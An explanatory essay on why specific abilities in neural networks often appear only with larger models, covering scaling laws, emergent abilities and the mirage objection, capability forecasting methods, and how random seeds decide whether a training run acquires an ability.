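# Why getting a specific capability from a neural network so often takes a larger model, and what this shows about controlling such systems

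## What engineers set in training, and what they get

A neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training is the automatic procedure that adjusts those values until the function produces useful outputs. The companies that build language models can forecast roughly how much better a larger network trained on more text will predict text on average. They have far less success training a network of fixed size to have a particular ability, such as adding three-digit numbers or finding a security flaw in a program. The ability often appears only once somebody has trained a larger network, sometimes without anyone aiming for it. How much control people have over what these systems can do depends on why this happens and how often it really does.

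### The ingredients

According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), four choices define a training run. The architecture is the arrangement of simple calculations that turns an input into an output. The data are the examples the network trains on. The objective is a formula that measures the network's error on those examples, and engineers call the result the loss. The learning rule determines how the network changes after each batch.

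The usual rule is that, for each adjustable value, the computer works out how steeply the loss would rise if that value went up a little, then moves the value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The formula is θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the values together, ∇L for the list of slopes, and η for the step size, which the engineer also picks. The computer then repeats this with the next batch. For most of the networks in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues ran 250,000 such steps, with about half a million tokens (short pieces of text) in each batch.

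Engineers decide how many adjustable values, called parameters or weights, a network has. A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters by Kaplan and colleagues' count, which leaves out the table that converts words into numbers. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, and so about 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's engineers chose the number of layers and the width, but training set the values of the parameters. For a given number of parameters, even the choice of layers and width matters less than one might guess. A network with 6 very wide layers and about as many parameters came within 3 percent of the 48-layer network's loss.

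The same is true of larger components, such as a transformer's attention heads. For each position in a text, a head computes how much to draw on each earlier position, and these weights form its attention pattern. After "the keys to the cabinet", for instance, a head might put most of its weight on "keys", which helps the network continue with "are" rather than "is". The engineer sets the number of heads, but whether any of them learns this pattern depends on training.

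Chance also affects the result. Training starts from random weights, and a number called the seed determines both those weights and the order of the training data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end with different weights, and only experiments can show how much their abilities differ.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that programmers of a neural network, unlike those of ordinary software, specify how it learns from data and never enter facts such as that apples grow on trees. It says a new model's capabilities are therefore "discovered, not designed". Simon and colleagues write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden", since anyone running the training can record every weight and every step. They attribute the difficulty to the complex interaction of the four ingredients, which current theory only partly explains.

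### Loss and the two stages of training

A language model's basic task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.1 after "I really like", that token contributes 2.30 to the average; at 0.5 it contributes 0.69. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, but no predictor can achieve this because the same words can be followed by different ones, such as "chocolate" or "cats" after "I really like".

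Pretraining is the first long stage, in which the model learns to predict a huge and varied body of text. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published its pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He measured them on the company's own code, which the models had not seen in training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8. These losses correspond to a typical probability on the correct next token of 37 percent for GPT-3.5, 40 percent for GPT-4, and over 45 percent for the recent models. The differences are small for models whose abilities differ so much. The blogger thezvi cautions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that such figures are hard to compare between companies, since each has its own data and its own way of cutting text into tokens.

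Post-training is a shorter stage that follows pretraining. Engineers may train the model on worked examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The pretraining loss does not reflect either method.

### Scaling laws

Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training. Developers usually raise all three together. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare them to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, where too little of one limits the yield however much there is of the others. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that gives the loss as a smooth function of scale.

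Kaplan and colleagues' version made the idea famous. They trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss L followed a power law. It is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation, provided the engineer divides that computation well between a larger network and more data. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^(−0.05) or about 0.89. Ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and a hundred times lowers it by about 21 percent. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the computation, about a million times, if the law held that far.

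The early advice on how to divide training computation between model size and data turned out to be flawed. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND for N parameters and D tokens, and an engineer with a fixed amount of computation can choose a larger model or more data. The 2020 advice was to use most of any increase for size, so that ten times the computation would go to a network 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the computation. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same computation as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The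 smaller model beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks.

Their formula was also different:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains even for an ideal predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little training data.

Researchers have since corrected a good deal in both papers. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) show that fits which leave out the loss floor, as the 2020 law does, can understate the exponents by more than half. They also trace much of the disagreement over how to balance model size against data to how parameters are counted. In their own small networks, they recovered the 2022 proportions when they counted the parameters of the word-embedding table, and something close to the 2020 proportions when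 they did not. They also found that the 2022 formula had nearly twice the error of more flexible methods when predicting losses left out of the fit.

Published exponents seem to disagree because some describe the total loss and others only the part above the floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) collects measurements with exponents near 0.05 for the total loss, while the Chinchilla work gives roughly 0.15 for the part above the floor. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the 2022 Chinchilla formula to its original data and got a floor of 1.82 and an exponent of 0.178 for the rest. With that exponent, ten times the computation cuts the part above the floor by a third. For a model of Chinchilla's size, however, the refitted formula puts the total loss at about 1.97, of which only 0.16 lies above the floor. Cutting that part by a third leaves a total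 of about 1.92, a drop of less than 3 percent, whereas an exponent of 0.05 for the total loss would give a drop of 11 percent. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller gains in loss will go with larger gains in ability, though he adds that nobody knows where the floor for his data lies.

Developers now rely somewhat less on the rule of thumb that people took from Chinchilla, 20 tokens per parameter. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that ratio is optimal only in the sense that it gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Developers now deliberately train small models on far more text, because small models cost less to run. The best ratio also seems to depend on the data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites a finding that models need fewer tokens per parameter when the text is better.

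Even with these corrections, loss falls smoothly with scale, and engineers still use small training runs to forecast the loss of large ones. The scaling laws forecast the average loss over all the text in the test set and contain no term for any particular ability.

### Acquiring an ability and eliciting one

A capability, or ability, is a task or class of tasks that a model can perform at a stated level under stated conditions. For example, "adds three-digit numbers correctly four times in five, without a calculator" is specific enough, but "can do arithmetic" is too vague. A model acquires an ability when training gives it one it lacked. Eliciting an ability means getting the model to show one that its weights already support.

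Researchers often use "elicit" both for drawing out a capability a model already has and for teaching it a new one. Pachocki says pretraining creates the model, and describes everything afterwards, including reinforcement learning, as ways to "elicit" what is latent in it. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 paper and now chief science officer at Anthropic, instead writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning *teaches* models to solve science problems and write code. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind use a third sense in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), where elicitation means finding the score a model could reach with about as much extra work as a motivated bad actor would put in, whether through further training, better prompts or more computation per answer. They acknowledge that there is always some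 way to improve the score, so it is unclear where to stop.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, yet scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either (0.876, against about 0.90) but scored only 137, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. These scores don't show whether reinforcement learning brought out abilities GPT-4o already had from pretraining or added new ones. If it only brought them out, pretraining at that scale had already produced most of o3's abilities. If it added new ones, a model can gain abilities with no improvement in its pretraining.

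Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish the two by whether the pretrained model could already produce the behaviour in practice, with a limited number of tries. They call the set of such behaviours the model's accessible support. Training that makes a behaviour in this set more frequent is elicitation, while training that enlarges the set is creation, which is the same as acquiring a capability.

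Reinforcement learning can seem to create an ability when it has only made rare right answers common. When the training keeps the model close to its pretrained state, the ideal result gives each answer a new probability proportional to p₀ × exp(R/β), where p₀ is the old probability, R is the reward and β is the strength of the tie to the pretrained model. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 22,000. A model that was right once in a thousand tries becomes right about 96 percent of the time, which on a test looks like a new ability. A model that was right once in a billion tries is still right less than once in ten thousand, so the same training has no visible effect on it.

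The line is not sharp. A language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so what it "could already produce" depends on how many tries one allows. Li and Liu offer accessible support as a diagnostic idea, without a single agreed measurement. One can still use it as a check by sampling the pretrained model many times before crediting later training with a new ability.

The check also guards against wrongly concluding that a small model lacks an ability. The model may have failed a test because the testers didn't find the way to bring the ability out. CSET gives the example of asking a model to "think step by step", which can make it much better at mathematics without changing its weights. Testers can generally show that a model has an ability, but they have much more trouble showing that it lacks one.

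### Two forms of the claim

The idea that specific abilities take larger models comes in two versions, and people slide between them.

The strong form of the claim is that no network gains a specific ability it lacks without more scale. One well-documented pair of networks would refute it if both had the same number of parameters, amount of data and computation, but only one acquired the ability because of some other change. All three have to be the same. Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size, but it had also seen more than four times as much text, so it shows that parameter count alone is the wrong measure of scale and does not refute the strong form.

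The weak form is that there is no general method for getting a chosen ability from a network of a fixed size. Such a method would take any ability and any number of parameters, and reliably return a network of that size with that ability. Some abilities may not fit into a given number of parameters under any setting of the weights, so the method would only have to find a suitable setting when one exists.

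The strong form implies the weak one, but the weak form could be true even if the strong one is false. Successes with particular abilities, even many of them, do not refute the weak form if each depended on a technique specific to that ability. An ability that only needed eliciting is not evidence against either form, because the network already had it, though it does remove one apparent case of an ability that required scale. The next sections test both forms, starting with how a smooth average can hide abrupt changes in single abilities.

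## Why average performance can be forecast and single abilities cannot

A scaling law forecasts a model's average loss over a great many tokens, and most abilities matter for only a few of them. If a model goes from always failing at three-digit addition to always succeeding, its average loss will hardly change, because very little text contains three-digit sums. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than any one day. The comparison shows how erratic details can produce a smooth average, but it doesn't explain why an ability should arrive abruptly instead of improving a little with each increase in scale.

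### Emergent capabilities

Researchers saw abilities appear abruptly when they compared models of the same family at different sizes. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. The version with 13 billion was correct 8 percent of the time, and the one with 175 billion 80 percent. Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25 percent. Every Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60 percent.

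*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases and gave the definition used in the later debate. A capability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, the score stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then climbs well above it, so extending the flat part of the line would not have predicted the climb.

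The model size needed for an ability can differ between model families. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 began to succeed at 13 billion parameters, but LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion. Wei and colleagues expected that better training data could lower such thresholds.

Experts can easily misread a score that stays flat as models grow. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size. OpenAI's researchers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested training a different kind of model of about the same size. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind as GPT-3, which also failed at 62 billion parameters but succeeded at 540 billion. A larger model was enough, though OpenAI's proposed redesign might have worked too.

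### The mirage objection

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, it earns the point with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
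|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 9.9 | 90% |

The model improves steadily in the first three columns, but its exam score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, a model in the top row would score exactly zero about nine times in ten, so a tester could easily conclude that it had no ability.

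Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many tokens of each answer were wrong, the jump became a gradual improvement. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the smallest models they tested scored above chance. They also looked at the emergent abilities previously reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92 percent appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, one for exact matches and one for multiple choice. That figure shows only where the claims came from, but their test on LaMDA is more direct. When they took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had seemed to jump and gave credit for the probability it put on the right option, the jumps disappeared.

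The objection explains much of the apparent suddenness, but it is much less help in forecasting, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A program with one wrong line may not run. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a December 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model gaining an ability to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump rises gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Someone who measures the jumps can predict when the athlete will clear the hurdle if they know its height. But for many reasoning tasks, Barak points out, nobody knows the necessary steps beforehand. The table above gives a forecast only because it assumes ten equally hard tokens.

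In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose scores were still flat. But they could not use the improving loss to predict the scale at which the scores would start to rise.

Some jumps also remain when the score is continuous. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, scored models on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, by the probability they gave to the right answer, and still saw performance stay flat and then rise. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that small networks trained on addition with different seeds still fall into separate good and bad clusters under a continuous measure. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous scores, in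 the loss on single examples and inside networks during training. Reported jumps therefore need checking case by case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends using a continuous score, varying the prompts, and looking for changes inside the network that come before the change in score.

### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

If at least some abilities arrive abruptly, the regular improvement in average performance needs an explanation. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that predicting text depends on a very long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and that a network either has a given quantum or lacks it. In this model, networks learn the most useful quanta first. Usefulness falls off as a power law, so the k-th quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional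 to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

The loss above the floor comes from all the skills the network has not learned yet. Their shares, from skill n+1 onwards, add up to a total roughly proportional to n^−α, which is another power law. If every skill takes up about the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the network, so the loss above the floor falls as a power of size, as in the scaling laws.

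For example, suppose α = 1, so that the shares fall as 1/k², and every token depends on one skill. A token adds 1 unit of extra loss if its skill is missing and none otherwise. Before any learning, the loss is therefore 1 unit above the floor.

| Skill learned | Share of tokens that need it | Loss above the floor afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 60.8% | 0.392 |
| 2nd | 15.2% | 0.240 |
| 3rd | 6.8% | 0.173 |
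| 4th | 3.8% | 0.135 |
| 5th | 2.4% | 0.110 |
| 6th | 1.7% | 0.093 |

The network acquires each skill all at once. An engineer who sees only the last column can still fit a curve to it and correctly forecast a loss of about 0.058 after ten skills, 0.030 after twenty and 0.015 after forty. But the engineer can't tell from that column whether the twentieth skill is three-digit addition or rhyming.

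The order in which a network learns the rarer skills barely affects its total loss. If one network learns the 100th skill and another learns the 101st in its place, their losses will differ by about a millionth of a unit, even if only one of them can now add three-digit numbers. An engineer can therefore forecast the total loss knowing only how quickly the skills' shares of it fall, but would need the ordered list of skills to predict which one comes next.

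Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem where they did know the list. They trained small networks on a mixture of 500 tasks, some much more common than others. In each task, the network saw 100 random bits and had to output whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. It had to learn from examples which three mattered. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly from the most common task to the least common, and the average loss fell smoothly. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 64 tasks, in which the fall in the average loss lasted about 23 times as long as the fall in a typical single task.

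The evidence from real language models is more mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens in Pythia, a public family of models of different sizes. For some tokens the loss dropped at a single model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills at once. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns comes in discrete pieces. They also had no repeated runs with different seeds, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

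In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways during training. They found that some groups improved abruptly while the overall loss curve stayed smooth. The examples in a group often had something recognisable in common, both in arithmetic and in English text. This is evidence that a smooth average can hide sudden gains, though it doesn't show that all learning works this way.

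The claim that networks learn skills in order of usefulness also needs amending. Minniti and colleagues propose that the time a network takes to learn a skill is proportional to the skill's difficulty divided by how often it is needed, and that the difficulty depends on what the network already knows. For instance, a network that has learned to square numbers can more easily learn to compute x^8, by squaring three times. In one experiment, they built complex tasks out of simpler ones. When the complex tasks appeared only slightly more often than the simple ones, the networks learned the simple ones first. When the complex tasks appeared five times as often, the networks mostly learned them first, without building on the simple ones. The order in which networks learn skills can therefore change with the training data.

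*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model usually treats skills as independent, and that researchers can identify them only after training, often as clusters that match no skill a person would recognise. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts well how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The model is best read as showing that smooth scaling laws and abrupt abilities are compatible, but it has not established what skills a real language model has.

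### Forecasting one named ability

Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. Their method for finding skills can't do this yet. It groups tokens that a model already predicts correctly and confidently, so it finds only skills the model already has.

Most forecasters start from test scores instead, and the simplest approach is to extend the trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as the pretraining loss fell. On the other tasks, scores jumped suddenly, were noisy, showed no trend, or got worse with scale. The pattern also depended on the set-up: CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another.

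Models with the same pretraining loss still tend to have the same abilities if they trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this holds across changes of size and architecture, and relies on it. An engineer can therefore expect a new model to match an existing one with the same loss. But when a model has a lower loss than any before it, there is no existing model to compare it with. If the regularity held exactly, no change of architecture could add one chosen ability during pretraining while the data and the average loss stayed the same. That would support the view that gaining a specific ability takes a larger model, or at least a lower loss, as long as the data stay the same.

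#### Fine-tuning small models on the task

Snell and colleagues looked for a way to predict an ability from models that don't yet have it. They took versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training and fine-tuned each one, training it further on examples of a task. The ability then appeared at a higher pretraining loss, meaning in weaker models, and more examples raised this threshold further. They fitted a curve to this shift, extended it back to the case where the model sees only the handful of examples in its prompt, and compared the result with models of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

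On all four tasks tested, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one, measured in pretraining loss. The forecasts worked a short way ahead. For MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they used models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed for the ability to appear. For CommonsenseQA and a grammar test, they needed models trained with about half that computation.

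They also applied the method to APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which Meta's Llama 2 models scored almost nothing. They predicted that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion, so they could not test this. They also don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It could be drawing out an ability the small model already has, or helping the model acquire the ability faster.

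#### Giving small models hints

The longest-range forecasts come from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, who made the tests easier for small models. One method shows the model part of a worked solution. Another mixes the model's choice of each token with that of a stronger model that has the full solution in front of it. With enough help, even very small models score above zero, and their scores rise smoothly both with the amount of help and with scale. Above a floor and below a ceiling, the fitted formula is an S-shaped curve in

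β₁C + β₂H + β₃

where C is the logarithm of the training computation, H is the amount of help, and the three β values come from the fit. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

A forecast based only on models trained with up to 10^20 arithmetic operations came within 3 percentage points of the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23, a thousand times as many. The true score was 25.9 percent. The usual method, fitted to the same small models, was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. These trials used models that already existed and left the large ones out of the fit. The forecasts also depended on averaging over seeds. With a single run at each small scale, the average error on GSM8K rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

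The method's thousandfold reach is far greater than Snell and colleagues managed, but it needs tests with correct worked solutions. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect such tests to become harder to build as models improve, because models will already do well on most problems people can write solutions for.

#### Watching for a precursor during training

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicts when an ability called induction will appear within a single training run. A network with this ability can continue a repeated passage by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Before a small transformer can do this, one of its attention heads usually learns to attend to the token immediately before the current one. Howe trained 30 tiny transformers that differed only in their random seeds and used the formation of that head as a warning. The warning came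 about 975 steps before induction appeared, a lead of roughly 15 percent of training. A warning based on the loss ranked the runs equally well but came only 50 steps ahead.

Howe then tested the rule on new runs without changing it. Induction appeared within the predicted 300-step window in all ten runs of a wider network, and in nine out of ten with a different artificial language. The rule failed in a language designed to break it, where looking at the previous token was useful for reasons other than induction. It predicted induction in all ten runs in which Howe had made induction impossible. Also requiring an early sign of copying removed these false alarms. The forecast therefore depended on knowing how the network performs the task, which researchers know for few abilities of large models.

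All of these methods start with an ability that someone has already named and can test. Ganguli and colleagues point out that people may not know a model has an ability until someone happens to give it the right input. Until then, a forecaster has no task to fine-tune on and no solution to turn into hints.

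## The same training recipe succeeds or fails by chance

A training run may fail to produce an ability even if an engineer can name it and test for it. Two runs can use the same architecture, amount of data and computation, and differ only in the random seed, yet one network learns the ability and the other doesn't. Most graphs of ability against scale don't show this variation, because researchers usually train only one network at each size.

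### Hundreds of runs at each size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add, using hundreds of different seeds at each size. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40 digits, so a network could pass only if it had learned a method that works beyond the lengths it had seen. The researchers made the task feasible by writing the digits in reverse order and labelling them, which made it easy for a network to match up the digits it had to add. Some networks had six layers with 1 to 12 attention heads per layer, and others had 1 to 12 layers with eight heads per layer.

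The smallest networks all failed on the longer sums. At three layers, or at two heads per layer, the results split into two groups, one that did well and one that still failed. Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum size for the ability. Larger networks succeeded more often, but success became the most common result only at a size well above the minimum. Someone who trained only one network per size would probably have mistaken that larger size for the minimum.

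The researchers counted a run as a success if it got more than 20 percent of the long sums exactly right. Above the minimum size, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and so did the average score among them. One can write the average score at a given size as

average = p × s + (1 − p) × f

where p is the probability that a run succeeds, s is the average score of successful runs and f is the average score of failed ones. The average can therefore improve because more runs succeed, because the successful runs get better, or both.

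A gradual rise in p can look like a jump. Suppose that networks of four increasing sizes succeed 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent of the time, and a researcher trains one of each. The most likely outcome (34 percent) is that the two smaller networks fail and the two larger ones succeed, which looks like a threshold between the second and third sizes. There is a 23 percent chance that only the largest network succeeds, which would make the threshold appear one size later. In about a quarter of cases, the ability appears at one size and is missing at a larger one.

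Larger networks aren't always more likely to succeed. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over some range of widths because fewer of the wider networks succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

Zhao and colleagues still found the two clusters when they switched to a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of an answer, averaged over all the sums. The measure is strict because one badly predicted digit determines the score for the whole sum, but it changes smoothly as the network's predictions improve.

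Chance can affect the result partly because the training data can fit more than one rule. In a grammar task from the same work, networks learned to turn statements into questions by moving a verb to the front. All the training examples fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the main auxiliary. For "the dog that can't bark can swim", the first rule gives the ungrammatical "can't the dog that bark can swim?" and the second gives "can the dog that can't bark swim?". A network using either rule scores close to 100 percent on examples like those in training, but on sentences where the rules give different questions, it scores either close to 100 percent or close to zero. An engineer therefore can't tell from the training loss which rule a network has learned.

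### Restarting part of a language model

Training a language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost far more, so Zhao and colleagues imitated separate training runs. They took two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They then trained all the weights further on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, repeating this with 80 different sets of random weights for each mixture, though an appendix gives the number as 20 for the larger model.

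When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to zero on the exam. Guessing would earn 25 percent, but these models didn't answer with a valid option at all. At 10 percent the runs split, with one group still near zero and the other at 25 percent or above. Above 20 percent, every run scored around the guessing level or better. Every run of the larger model already did so at 10 percent, and its runs split at much lower shares of exam questions. So more relevant data and a larger model had similar effects on the chance of success.

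The split also appeared in a continuous measure, the models' loss on the answers. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the distribution of losses had a single peak. With 10 percent exam questions, a single-peaked distribution would produce two groups this distinct less than once in a thousand times.

This design takes much less compute than separate pretraining, but the evidence is weaker. All the runs inherit the same lower layers, so the experiment cannot show how chance affects the early part of training. The smaller model had also scored 39.5 percent on MMLU before the researchers replaced its last layers. Much of what it knew probably remained in the layers they kept, and "success" mostly meant learning to answer in the right format again, which is closer to eliciting an ability than to acquiring one. The smaller model also went through its training data twice and the larger one five times,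 so some of the larger model's reliability may come from the extra training. Zhao and colleagues hope that others will check whether the split also appears when language models train from scratch with different seeds.

### Ten complete runs of each Pythia model

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five small Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, from nine new random seeds each. With the originals, this gives ten seeds per size. Each run lasted the full 143,000 steps, about 300 billion tokens, and the researchers saved 154 checkpoints per run. They stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost.

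Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used these models to find when an ability appears. In their main test, the model is given a string of numbers, then the same string without its last token, which it must predict. They counted a run as successful if the model's top prediction at the end of training was the correct token. For each successful run, they searched the saved versions of the model for the first one that predicted the token correctly.

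Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the string, although others of the same size did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds succeeded. The larger models also learned earlier on average, but at every size the timing varied from seed to seed. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then shot up between one saved version and the next, so the jump doesn't come from all-or-nothing scoring.

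Baherwani and colleagues saw the same general behaviour in three other tasks, including one in which the model must identify who receives something. After "John and Mary went out, and John gave a book to", the next word should be "Mary". They note that most seeds often fail to produce this ability even at around 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2.

#### Copying attention patterns from later in training

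The researchers then looked for what had changed inside the network. They compared the first saved version that could do a task with the one just before it, which could not. They gave both versions the same prompt and made one attention head in the earlier version use the attention pattern of the same head in the later one, changing nothing else. They repeated this for each head and picked the 16 that most raised the probability of the right answer, leaving out heads that had only shifted their attention to the first token.

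Copying all these heads' attention patterns into the earlier version recovered most of the later version's performance. The earlier version could therefore already turn the right information into the right answer, but on these tasks its attention heads hadn't yet learned where to find that information. In the string-copying task, one of the important heads attended to the previous token and another to the matching place in the earlier string, and the network needed both.

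The evidence is limited because each task consisted of a single prompt, and Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on that same prompt. When they tried several copying prompts, the ability arrived at different steps for different prompts. The important heads for different prompts overlapped about five times as much as chance would predict, but the overlap was far from complete. They also copied patterns only between two neighbouring versions from the same run, which does not show that a run that never learns to copy would succeed if given the right patterns. In separate experiments on artificial tasks, however, supplying the pattern during training made learning much easier.

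#### Parts of a network that arrive on schedule

Some components depend much less on the seed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, with nine seeds per size. These heads formed after roughly 1,000 steps in every seed, slightly earlier in larger models. A curve based only on the training step accounted for 95 percent of the variation in how strongly the models' best such head attended to the previous token. The layer where the heads formed varied between seeds.

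Researchers can even predict when the heads responsible for induction will form. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits the number of steps with

steps = e^α × B^(−0.47) × C^(−0.59)

where B is the number of text passages per step, C is the length of each passage and α is about 13.5. Doubling the length of the passages brings these heads about a third sooner. The formula fitted well across three seeds in each of six set-ups. Both kinds of head help to predict a great deal of ordinary text, which may be why their timing is regular. A rarer skill, with less effect on the loss, may leave more to chance.

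The Pythia runs refute the strong form of the claim about scale, at least for small networks and simple abilities. Two models of the same size, trained on the same amount of data with the same computation, can differ in whether they copy a string because of the seed alone. Defenders of the strong form could reply that finding a good seed also takes computation, because the failed runs use it too.

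### The cost of trying again

If each run independently has probability p of success, the probability that n runs all fail is (1 − p)^n. For p = 30 percent, eight runs all fail 5.8 percent of the time and nine runs 4.0 percent of the time. An engineer who wants a 95 percent chance of at least one success therefore needs nine. In general, for a target probability z, the number is

n = ln(1 − z) / ln(1 − p)

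rounded up. Poli and Yilmaz (2026), in *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy*, use this formula to measure the cost of training, adapting an approach that John Koza developed in 1992 for programs that evolve by trial and error.

| Chance of success per run | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one success | Average number of runs if the engineer stops at the first success |
|---|---|---|
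| 5% | 59 | 20 |
| 10% | 29 | 10 |
| 30% | 9 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 |
| 80% | 2 | 1.25 |

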